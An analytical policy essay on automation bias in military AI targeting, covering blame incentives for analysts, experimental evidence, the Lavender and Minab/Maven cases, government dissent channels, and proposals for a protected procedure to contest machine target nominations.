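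Following a machine is often sensible. If a system classifies 95 percent of buildings correctly, and an analyst looking at the same pictures classifies 80 percent correctly, the analyst should usually defer to it. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that commanders ask whether a system has a well-defined purpose, whether its data support its conclusions, and whether the operator understands its output. A model trained on overhead images of Houston, for example, may not work on images of Germany or Russia. An analyst also has reason to stop deferring when he has information the system lacks, for example that a supposed naval building has a soccer pitch beside it.

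Commanders also need to see the alternatives to a recommendation before they can choose one. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes software that filters out the alternatives and presents a commander with a single "best" target. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that this differs from automation bias because the commander never sees the other options. Teaching the commander to be skeptical of the displayed target would not reveal those options.

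### How blame changes the decision

Blame asymmetry means that people are punished more for an error if they went against a system's advice than if they followed it. An analyst who thinks the system is probably wrong may therefore still be safer following it.

Let q be the chance that a nomination is wrong, b_f the blame for following a wrong nomination, and b_o the blame for rejecting a right one. Let s be the social cost of objecting, such as an irritated commander, which the analyst pays whoever turns out to be right. On average, following the nomination costs the analyst q × b_f, while overriding it costs (1 − q) × b_o + s. An analyst interested only in self-protection therefore overrides if

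q > (b_o + s) / (b_f + b_o).

The table applies this to some invented values.

| Blame for following a wrong nomination (b_f) | Blame for rejecting a right one (b_o) | Social cost (s) | Overrides if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 71% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 86% |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 29% |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | Never overrides |

Suppose an analyst's penalty for losing a real target is 2 if no system had recommended it and 5 if one had. This difference in blame alone raises the probability of error at which the analyst will object from 50 to 71 percent, and a commander who mildly disapproves of objections raises it to 86 percent. Under that commander, an analyst who thinks a nomination is 80 percent likely to be wrong will still approve it. If the unit instead punishes wrong strikes more severely and tolerates objections, the threshold falls to 29 percent.

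Even 29 percent may be far too high, because the formula omits harm to the people in the building. If a wrong strike does 100 units of harm and losing a real target does 10, the force should not strike any target with more than about a 9 percent chance of being wrong.

If the penalty an analyst expects for overriding the machine (s) is greater than the benefit of correcting its error (b_f), the analyst will not override, even when certain the machine is wrong. Psychological safety lowers s, but a friendly team cannot protect an analyst from an inquiry into why a bomber escaped. Software design can also affect s. Talbert warns that approval becomes the default if it takes one click to approve a target and five to question it.

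The closest published model is in McLaughlin and Spiess's *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022). In it, a decision-maker, such as a judge considering bail, incurs an extra penalty for any mistake that goes against the recommendation. When the recommendation is to take the riskier action, the model's threshold is the same as the one above with s set to zero. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the penalty makes people follow recommendations too often and underuse their own knowledge. As one remedy, they propose that the algorithm make no recommendation in the cases where it is least certain.

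The blame in the formula also depends on whether anyone discovers the error. A wrongly rejected target may reveal himself by attacking, while a wrong strike may never be properly investigated. Even after the 2021 Kabul strike was properly investigated, the Pentagon punished nobody. If analysts conclude that b_f is close to zero, approving the nomination is nearly always safer for them.

### Evidence from judges and doctors

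Bail judges in Kentucky provide some of the best evidence that a recommendation can change behavior without adding much information. They already had a computed risk level for each defendant. In June 2011, a new policy also recommended against requiring money for release if the risk was low or moderate. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares these cases with high-risk cases, which received no such recommendation.

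Lenient decisions rose by about 50 percent in the low- and moderate-risk cases. Part of this increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cutoff. Her explanation is that the recommendation's designers take some of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime, which means a lower b_f in the formula.

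But Albright did not measure blame, and judges may also have followed the recommendation because they thought the state wanted more leniency. Experiments with mock jurors test blame more directly. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. Participants judged the doctor more favorably for accepting an AI system's advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the system advised unusual care, they judged the doctor no more favorably for rejecting the advice than for accepting it. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, participants were more likely to side against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality if an AI system had detected it.

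An analyst who rejects a nomination and lets a real attacker go is in a similar position to the radiologist. But a patient harmed by a radiologist's mistake can sue, while the family of someone killed in a wrong strike seldom has a court to go to. Superiors assign most of the blame in a strike cell, and they may care more about lost targets than a jury would.

Software may also make people feel less responsible, regardless of how others judge them. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that military decision aids could weaken accountability by reducing users' sense of moral agency.

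### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simplified flying task. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always accurate. On six occasions the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. On six others it failed to announce an event, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

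These students estimated that about 82 percent of the machine's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 percent. They followed its bad advice even though they underestimated its accuracy, so warning analysts that a system makes mistakes may not be enough to make them check it.

The students with the aid also responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of 100 compared with 84 for the others. A force that removed its software because of automation bias could therefore make more mistakes in total. Which mistakes matter more depends on the task, and missing a gauge reading is much less serious than bombing a school.

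A second reviewer may not help much. In a related experiment published in 2000, Skitka and her colleagues found that two-person crews made these errors as often as people working alone. This is discouraging for strike cells that rely on several people looking at the same screen.

The results on accountability are mixed. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick as evidence that holding people accountable improves their performance. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found no significant effect from imposing accountability on professional pilots in simulated flights, though pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did better. The effect probably also depends on what people are accountable for. A commander who holds analysts accountable for the number of targets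 they process gives them a reason to check less.

Horowitz and Kahn studied the question with a military task, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

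People who knew a moderate amount about AI were more likely to change their answers after AI advice than people who knew little or a lot. The estimated rate was 20 percent among those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent in the middle, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. The advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. But the pattern suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make analysts more deferential.

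In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 members of the earlier public sample who had attended university and were no older than 25. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent and the public group in 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public group, after adjusting for differences such as accuracy in practice rounds.

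Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when told that their adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested. This difference had little effect on the public. The cadets' reliance was better justified, though the study cannot establish that their training was the reason.

None of these participants faced an angry commander or an inquiry, so the experiments measure over-reliance among people who risk little blame. A cadet who rejects bad advice in a survey might accept it in a strike cell if b_o and s were high enough.

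### When overriding makes things worse

Making recommendations easier to override helps only if people override the right ones. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges made override decisions that were no better than random. An analyst who rejects target nominations on instinct could similarly let real targets go while protecting few civilians.

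But a similar comparison in targeting would favor the algorithm less. The bail algorithm predicts outcomes that courts routinely record, such as whether a defendant fails to appear. A force often never learns who was in the building it bombed, so it has less evidence about whether its software or its analysts are more accurate.

The West Point experiment also seems to show considerable distrust. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures may be inflated. The analysis was supposed to include only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but it covers 1,592 trials from the public, about as many as if it had included every easy round with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45 percent ≈ 1,580). Many of the apparent rejections may therefore have come from people who had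 already answered correctly and had no reason to change.

The same paper cites the Vincennes as a case of harmful distrust, stating that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. This overstates what the system did, because its data showed that the aircraft was climbing but not that it was an airliner.

### Twenty seconds for a name

The best-known claim about rushed review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system used in the Gaza war. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorizing a strike, mainly to check that the target was male, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

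The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful.

Researchers also disagree about the reports. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, cite Israel's reported use of these systems to argue that they now help to identify, select and nominate targets, and could exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the initial reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the levels of confidence its commanders accepted.

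The military's account and the officers' account could both be partly true, because a tired officer can finish an independent examination required by the rules in 20 seconds. The public evidence does not show how common such brief reviews were. Knowing the average review time would not resolve much either, since an analyst may have studied some of the names for days beforehand.

If commanders had accepted a known error rate, individual reviewers had little reason to resist it. A reviewer who approved a wrong name would have been following policy, so b_f would be close to zero. With the invented values in the last row of the table, such a reviewer would never override the machine's recommendation. Training reviewers to be more skeptical would not change their incentives, so the remedy would have to start with the commanders who set the policy.

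At the reported 10 percent error rate, a reviewer starts with a 10 percent chance that a name is wrong. Raising that chance to the 29 percent threshold takes evidence that is 3.6 times as likely if the name is wrong as if it is right, and raising it to 86 percent takes evidence that is 54 times as likely. Confirming that the target is a man does not provide evidence nearly that strong, because most of the men whom the system could have marked by mistake would pass the same check.

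### What Central Command expected of Maven

Officials involved in the Minab investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some staff at US Central Command expected the Maven targeting software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why the staff expected this. The officials also said that some personnel had relied too much on Maven's AI.

A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that the software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from the contract.

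Palantir's answer may be correct about the contract, but it doesn't settle who should have noticed the misunderstanding. Some Palantir employees work at Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running, so the company may have had a chance to learn what users expected. The military could have told its staff which checks the software performed.

If the officials are right, staff may have made errors of omission by treating the absence of a warning as evidence that a record was correct. Suppose that 5 percent of old records are wrong. An analyst who believes that the software catches nine in ten of these errors will put the chance that an unflagged record is wrong at about 0.5 percent. If the software does not check for outdated records, the chance is still 5 percent, well above the roughly 1 percent that justified pausing a strike on a building in the earlier example. An analyst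 with this mistaken belief would therefore decide not to pause, even without fearing blame.

After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Palantir has not published how many errors they find or miss.

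These functions make the staff's original expectation more reasonable, but they could also encourage people to check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen Maven catch several outdated records may be less likely to look for any it missed.

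## Formal dissent channels and the protection they give

An analyst who doubts a recommendation from a machine or a commander may decide that objecting will hurt them more than keeping quiet. A protected channel is meant to change that by guaranteeing an answer to the objection and preventing reprisals, such as a bad evaluation or an unwanted transfer.

Few dissent channels reliably protect the objector and also require the institution to answer. A right to dissent allows someone to object, while a duty to dissent makes silence an offense. Neither obliges the institution to respond, so an employee can be fully entitled to send memos and still have nobody read them. A duty can make the objector look less disloyal, because reporting the problem was required rather than voluntary.

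| Channel | Position of the individual | What the institution owes |
|---|---|---|
| State Department's Dissent Channel | A right to object | A substantive reply |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission's differing professional opinion | A right to object | A panel's review and a decision |
| Dissenting note in an intelligence estimate | No individual right, because the note belongs to an agency | Space in the document |
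| Analytic ombudsman | A right to complain | Advice, and possibly an inquiry |
| Report of a suspected law-of-war violation | A duty to report | A report to higher command and an investigation |

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

In 1970, more than 50 American diplomats signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia. Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel* recounts that President Nixon demanded that the State Department fire them, but the department did not. It recognized a right to dissent in 1971 and formally created the Dissent Channel in 1972.

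The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) lets a diplomat dissent on a substantive question of foreign policy by cable or memo, without a superior clearing the text. An ambassador must promptly authorize the message's transmission even if he disagrees with it. The Secretary of State's policy planning staff gives copies to the Secretary and a few other senior officials. The staff acknowledges the message within two working days and normally sends a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. Superiors may not punish the author or hold the dissent against him in an evaluation.

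Contractors may not use the channel. A similar rule in the armed forces would have excluded the lead screener in the Uruzgan case, who worked for a contractor.

Diplomats sent an average of almost nine messages a year through the channel between 1972 and 2017, according to Berndt and Holzer. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 study by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that some former officials attribute such low numbers to people being comfortable dissenting informally. Others told the group that they feared retaliation or saw the channel as a last resort that marked its users as troublemakers.

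The ban on reprisal has not always worked. In 1978, a State Department board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labor officer in Australia, for using the channel. The board removed several poor ratings from Purcell's file but did not punish the ambassador, and Purcell had already retired under pressure. In the 1990s, the department's inspector general confirmed that Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, had retaliated against two subordinates. She received a reprimand but kept her post. The inspector general did not substantiate the allegations made in 2014 and 2015. That office doesn't separately track reprisals for using the channel, so nobody can calculate how often they occur.

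### Nuclear safety reviews

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants, goes further by requiring someone to resolve the disagreement. POGO describes the process, which the commission set up in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident.

An employee or contractor can submit a "differing professional opinion" against a final decision after trying to settle the matter informally or explaining why they did not try. A surrogate can submit it to keep the author anonymous. The program manager then sets up a panel of at least three people, from outside the chain of command where possible. One of them is supposed to come from a list the objector provides. The panel first writes a summary of the dispute that all parties accept. It then examines documents, interviews staff and reports to a senior official, who decides. An employee, though not a contractor at a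 power plant, can appeal.

Most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, against a target of 120. Even so, 89 percent of the objectors who answered a 2013 survey considered the review timely. But in one survey of people who had dissented, every respondent reported at least some negative consequences.

In 2006 the commission added a simpler "non-concurrence" process for decisions that are not yet final. Between 2010 and 2018, staff used it almost 15 times a year and the older process just over three times a year. The newer process is the closer model for objecting to a strike, because that objection also has to come before the decision is final, although the process was built for engineering disputes rather than decisions about fleeting targets.

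### Dissenting notes and the ombudsman

When American intelligence agencies write a joint estimate, an agency that disagrees can record its view in the text or a footnote. In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The bureau was right, but its dissent did not prevent the American invasion five months later. Because the dissent was in writing, investigators could later establish who had doubted the claim.

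An analyst whose own agency rejects his view has no such note, but he can go to an analytic ombudsman, an official who hears complaints about bias or political pressure in intelligence work. A 2004 law gave the Director of National Intelligence's office an ombudsman who can advise, arbitrate and open inquiries, and other agencies have similar officials. An ombudsman can recommend changes to an assessment but does not take over writing it.

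### The duty to report a war crime

Members of the US armed forces have a duty to report suspected violations of the law of war. Under the Pentagon's 2020 directive on the subject, they normally report to their chain of command. If their superiors may be involved, they can go to a military lawyer, the military police or an inspector general instead. Commanders must pass credible reports upward quickly, and the military must investigate.

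Under the directive, a commander or another responsible official decides whether the information is credible enough to make an incident reportable. The duty to report covers possible violations, not honest mistakes, so an analyst who had doubts about a wrongly bombed house may have important information but no duty to report it. Reporting an incident also does not guarantee a serious response, as the lawyer who reported the Baghuz bombing discovered.

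### What the law protects

The Military Whistleblower Protection Act of 1988 forbids reprisals against service members for any lawful communication with a member of Congress or an inspector general. It also protects reports to the chain of command, but only if the service member reasonably believes they contain evidence of a violation of law, gross mismanagement, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

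The law protects a complaint to an inspector general after a strike more clearly than a warning to a commander before it. A sergeant might, for example, be half sure that a figure on her screen is a child. If she warns the colonel and he later gives her a bad evaluation for disrupting the team, she may have to argue that her doubt was evidence of an offense or a public danger. If she writes to an inspector general a week after the strike, her letter is protected whether or not it describes an offense.

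The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 created a separate route for intelligence staff. An employee takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge its credibility. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. An urgent concern can be a serious abuse, a violation of law or a deficiency in an intelligence activity, but the act excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". The act did not ban reprisals, but a presidential directive in 2012 and a law in 2014 did. Both also restrict the use of security clearances as punishment.

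These rules let people take classified complaints to cleared officials, but they don't protect someone who takes the same material to a newspaper. They are also least helpful in disputes of judgment, because two analysts can honestly disagree about whether a man is carrying a rifle or a shovel without either accusing anyone of misconduct. The government's lawyers for federal whistleblowers told POGO that nobody had yet tested whether civilian whistleblower law covers the use of a dissent channel. In 2019 two members of Congress tried to create a protected channel for policy dissent at the Pentagon, but failed.

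Remedies can be slow. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2015 that the Pentagon inspector general's investigations of military reprisal cases had taken an average of 526 days over the previous two fiscal years, when the requirement was 180. In that time, an officer could miss a promotion and have to leave the service before anyone ruled in his favor.

### The cables on Syria and Afghanistan

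In 2016, 51 diplomats used the Dissent Channel to call for American military strikes on the Syrian government. The memo leaked, and Secretary of State John Kerry met several of the diplomats. According to press reports cited by POGO, he sympathized with their arguments, but the policy did not change. The United States first deliberately struck Syrian government forces in April 2017, under a different president and after a chemical attack, so there is little reason to credit the memo for that strike. The dissenters were asking for more force, so a dissent channel does not always act as a restraint.

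On 13 July 2021, 23 staff members at the US embassy in Kabul sent a cable warning that Afghanistan's government could soon collapse and urging the State Department to speed up its evacuation plans. Kabul fell on 15 August. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later testified that he factored such messages "into my thinking and into my actions". The administration announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with Americans the day after the cable, too soon for the cable to have prompted a plan of that size. Nobody outside the department can tell how much else the cable influenced.

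Blinken's attention mattered more here than the channel's rules, which allowed 30 working days for a reply. A reply on that timetable could have arrived as late as 24 August, nine days after Kabul fell.

### The Central Command complaint

The best-documented test of the intelligence channels began on 28 May 2015, when an analyst at Central Command wrote to the Defense Intelligence Agency's (DIA) inspector general. He alleged that senior intelligence officers were changing assessments to make the war against Islamic State look more successful. A second analyst made similar allegations.

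Officials initially questioned whether the 1998 act covered the analyst, because he was a DIA employee working at a military command, according to the House Joint Task Force on CENTCOM Intelligence Analysis (2016). His complaint still reached the congressional committees, and the House later passed a bill to remove the doubt.

The task force found that the command's assessments of four campaigns in Iraq were consistently more optimistic than those of other agencies. In a 2015 survey of the command's intelligence staff, 40 percent of analysts said they had experienced an attempt to distort or suppress intelligence in the past year. Leaders had also arranged to be told when analysts wanted to dissent formally from other agencies' work. Four analysts declined to speak to the task force, which suspected that some feared reprisals.

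The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017), however, found no falsification, no intentional or systematic distortion, and no misconduct. Its investigators interviewed 120 witnesses and compared the drafts and final versions of 140 intelligence products. Over the whole period, the edits showed no statistically significant tilt, though from October 2014 to January 2015 more edits made Islamic State look weaker than made it look stronger.

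The two inquiries' findings are partly compatible. The task force compared the assessments with events and with other agencies' views, while the inspector general mainly asked whether leaders had meant to mislead. Assessments can be too optimistic without anyone intending it, particularly when editors trust favorable reports from officers in the field. The inspector general had far more evidence than the task force, which did not receive all the documents it requested. The task force's three members were also all Republicans, examining a Democratic administration's war.

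Both inquiries found that many analysts distrusted their leaders. Glenn Fine, then acting inspector general, told Congress that almost half of the command's analysts who gave his investigators an opinion thought someone was skewing the intelligence (*Statement of Glenn A. Fine*, 2017). Some had stopped submitting assessments they expected their leaders to dislike. House committee leaders called the perception of distortion "understandable and widespread" (quoted in Government Executive, *Pentagon Watchdog Clears CENTCOM Intel Officers of ‘Cooking the Books’*, 2017).

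The inspector general recommended that the DIA explain its ombudsman to new analysts, which suggests that some analysts had not known where to take a complaint. He also asked the Joint Staff to check whether the command was using red teams as an existing order required. General Joseph Votel, who had taken over the command, said in a statement published by CENTCOM (2017) that the command was acting on the recommendations.

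The findings came 20 months after the first letter, too late for most decisions the disputed assessments could have influenced. The inspector general rejected the complaint's main charge, but the investigation it prompted seems to have done some good before it ended. The task force heard that conditions slowly began to improve once the investigation started, and by August 2016 the command had reversed many of the changes that analysts disliked.

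### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The State Department's *Post Organization* (2026), a manual chapter updated in April 2026, still lets staff use the Dissent Channel "without fear of pressure or penalty". Rules from the State Department (2026) also exempt the channel's messages from the review that applies to employees' other communications on official matters. Under the 1998 rules, the chair of a staff body called the Open Forum monitored the channel. But the manual's entries on the Open Forum and the policy planning staff contain only a note, dated April 2025, that they are under review (State Department, 2025). It is unclear who now monitors how the department handles dissent.

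One message opposed the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development. The Foreign Service Journal (2026), published by the diplomats' association, credits the message with prompting congressional inquiries, but the administration still dismantled the agency.

In May 2026 the department finished dismissing nearly 250 diplomats (Hansler, 2026, *As global crises multiply, scores of US diplomats say they have been*). The department says it was eliminating redundant posts, and there is no evidence that it chose people for using the channel. Even so, a diplomat worried about further cuts has more reason to avoid attention. In AFSA's survey *Trust is Gone* (2026), some of the 1,061 respondents said their reports had to reflect Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported. People with grievances may have been more likely to respond, and AFSA is campaigning against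 the administration's personnel policies, so the survey is better evidence that such pressure exists than of how common it is.

The military's main route for complaints has also changed. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, along with many other inspectors general in January 2025. That September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul of the complaints process and promised to end frivolous and anonymous complaints. Baseless allegations can hold up officers' careers for years, and faster decisions would help both those officers and honest complainants. But losing anonymity is more serious for a junior analyst who wants to report the colonel who writes his evaluation.

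### Does a channel absorb dissent?

Critics argue that a formal channel mainly benefits management. The objector writes a memo, feels he has done his duty and goes back to work, while leaders can cite the channel as proof that they welcome criticism. William Macomber, a senior official when the Dissent Channel began, acknowledged part of this, saying of dissent that "we want to keep it in the house". Joseph Cassidy, who challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq about five years after the invasion, later heard informally that his memo had merit but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

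Berndt and Holzer reply that dissents have led to policy reviews, changed the timing of decisions and influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later. Holzer helped to run the channel, so she is well placed to know, but she also has a stake in its reputation. The recent messages that would support their claim are still classified.

The other reply is that a written record creates accountability later, even if it changes nothing at the time. This depends on who can obtain the record. Thomas Boyatt, who had handled Cyprus policy at the State Department, criticized American policy there in a 1974 dissent memo. A House committee subpoenaed the memo the following year, but Secretary of State Henry Kissinger persuaded the committee to accept a blend of several documents that disguised what Boyatt had written. The public had to wait more than 30 years for the memo. History News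 Network's *Department of State’s Dissent Channel Revealed* describes dozens of old cables and replies that the department released only after a lawsuit. Because of the suit, the department must release messages once they are more than 25 years old, when most of those responsible will have retired.

Congress got the Afghanistan cable sooner, though it took two years and a determined committee chairman from the opposing party. In 2023, after a subpoena and a threat to hold Blinken in contempt, the State Department let members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee read the cable without the signers' names. The members could then compare the warning with what officials had said at the time, which would have been much harder if the embassy staff had only spoken up in meetings.

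## Proposals for a protected way to contest machine nominations

American officials have channels for dissenting from a foreign policy, disputing a nuclear safety decision or reporting a suspected war crime, but nobody designed these channels for an analyst who thinks a building on tomorrow's target list is a school.

On 24 July 2026 Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth which formal procedures let analysts report concerns about potential targets, and which lead to a review afterwards. He also asked why the school at Minab had stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence warned that it should come off. In his other four questions, he asked when the Pentagon's report on the strike would appear, how far it had got, who still had to approve it, and by what criteria.

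Kaine requested answers by 14 August, and it is unclear whether he received any. The published targeting manual lets analysts raise doubts but doesn't let any single analyst stop a nomination, so a full answer may depend on classified or local procedures. Kaine also wrote that the military kept revalidating the school as a target after an analyst raised concerns in 2019. If that is right, there would have been several chances under a working procedure to show someone the analyst's note.

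In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether artificial intelligence had identified the Iranian school that was struck as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). The people who handled the site before the strike included intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, target planners, lawyers and commanders, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, a German account of Bloomberg's investigation. Another human check would have helped only if the reviewer had current information and a way to act on it.

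### What researchers and the Red Cross propose

The International Committee of the Red Cross comes closest to asking for a right to object. Its paper *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* recommends designing and using decision-support systems so that people can "understand and challenge" their outputs and have enough time to deliberate. It also recommends that users be able to check an output against another source and disregard it.

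The ICRC worries that one system can merge several analyses into a single recommendation. The user can then decide only whether to trust the system. An analyst who is willing to object may have nothing specific to challenge, because the screen doesn't show which record or assumption led to the nomination. The ICRC does not specify who should hear a challenge, or what should happen to the target in the meantime.

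Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, concentrate on responsibility. They point out that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that only recommends targets. They would extend it in four ways:

- The military would name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force.
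- Human operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle.
- The system would keep logs and a readable record of its reasoning.
- Lawyers would review the software itself as a "means or method of warfare".

The second requirement would take a lot of staff. Suppose software produces 1,000 nominations a day and each gets a ten-minute review at each of four stages. That is about 667 hours of work a day, which would take 56 people working twelve-hour shifts. A force with fewer people would probably keep the reviews but make them shorter.

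A readable record of a system's reasoning would give an objector something to examine, provided it shows what actually produced the recommendation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore want the Pentagon to buy only systems whose records are faithful. Even a faithful record can mislead if its source is out of date. Military Times reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, which is embedded in Maven, drafts legal justifications for strikes. A justification based on a ten-year-old record may read as well as one based on yesterday's satellite picture.

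Brian Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule" in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and the approval process, and a public explanation of the system's role. Similarly, in software engineering, a team whose service fails too often stops releasing new versions until it has fixed the problem. According to Hudson, the Red Cross has also recommended retesting or suspending military AI systems if there are concerns about their reliability, safety or legality.

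Hudson's rule is a kind of halt authority over a whole system. It would come too late for the people whose deaths trigger it, and "comparable missions" could be hard to define. Hudson, citing Reuters, writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. A broad suspension after Minab would therefore have forced most of the campaign back to slower methods. A narrower one might have covered only fixed sites with old records, which would have addressed the known error while disrupting the campaign far less.

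### The 2027 defense bill

Congress could write any of these ideas into its annual defense bill, but the bill had no final text by mid-November 2026. The House narrowly passed its version on 22 July, according to Gungor and Guldogan's *US House passes defense authorization bill* (2026). Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version the week before. As of 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a joint bill, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill together with the Pentagon's funding, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. An analyst cited in Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* thought both the bill and the funding would slip into early 2027, after Democrats take control of Congress.

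Hudson writes that the House Armed Services Committee's draft would direct the Pentagon to extend its AI policy to systems that support target development and recommend engagements. That would close much of the gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways identify in the current directive, but the Pentagon would decide what the extended policy requires.

The House bill would also create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. An analyst might be able to use it to report that an image-recognition model keeps mistaking buses for missile launchers. It is less clear that the program would cover an error like the one at Minab, because Palantir could argue that an outdated military record is a data problem and that the software worked as intended.

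The Senate committee's version would withhold 75 percent of Hegseth's travel budget until he hands over civilian-harm investigations of Minab and of three strikes in Yemen in 2025, according to Military Times' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026). That could force the release of reports on past strikes. But as these outlets describe the two bills, neither would give an analyst a right to contest a nomination or require anyone to answer a challenge.

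### An objection procedure, part by part

A complete procedure would have to combine parts of these proposals with rules from existing dissent channels and lessons from past strikes. The middle column of the table contains only what a source proposes or asks about, and the rules in the right column are inferences.

| Part | Nearest proposal in a source | Inferred rule, and its basis |
|---|---|---|
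| Who may object | Kaine asks about analysts, and the ICRC refers to users | Anyone who works with the nomination, including contractors (nuclear safety reviews) |
| Does the objection suspend the nomination? | Hudson would suspend a system, but only after grave harm | Yes for planned strikes, no for fleeting targets (the cost of a pause) |
| Who reviews it | Kaine asks what review follows, and Hudson wants an independent one after harm | Someone outside the team that nominated the target (nuclear safety reviews) |
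| Deadline | None, though the ICRC wants enough time to deliberate | An answer before the final check, or the target comes off that day's list (Toyota's cord) |
| Does it follow the target into every database? | None, though Kaine asks why the school stayed listed | Yes, attached to the location (Minab) |
| Anonymity | None | The reviewer knows the objector's name and the commander does not (nuclear safety reviews) |
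| Protection from reprisal | None specific to targeting | Yes, even if the objection turns out to be wrong (State Department's Dissent Channel) |
| Signed and logged waivers | Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a named accountable person and logs | A signature and a reason for each target (Minab) |

Including contractors matters because they may see problems that uniformed staff miss. The lead screener over Uruzgan was a contractor. Palantir also has employees at Central Command's headquarters, and one of them might be the first to realize that staff are relying on a check the software doesn't perform.

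The reviewer needs information from outside the target folder. For a building, that could be a recent satellite image, a map of local schools and an internet search; the school at Minab, for example, had its own website.

An objection also has to remain available, possibly for years. The procedure would have to accept objections to database records as well as to nominations, because there may have been no nomination to contest when the analyst wrote the 2019 note about Minab.

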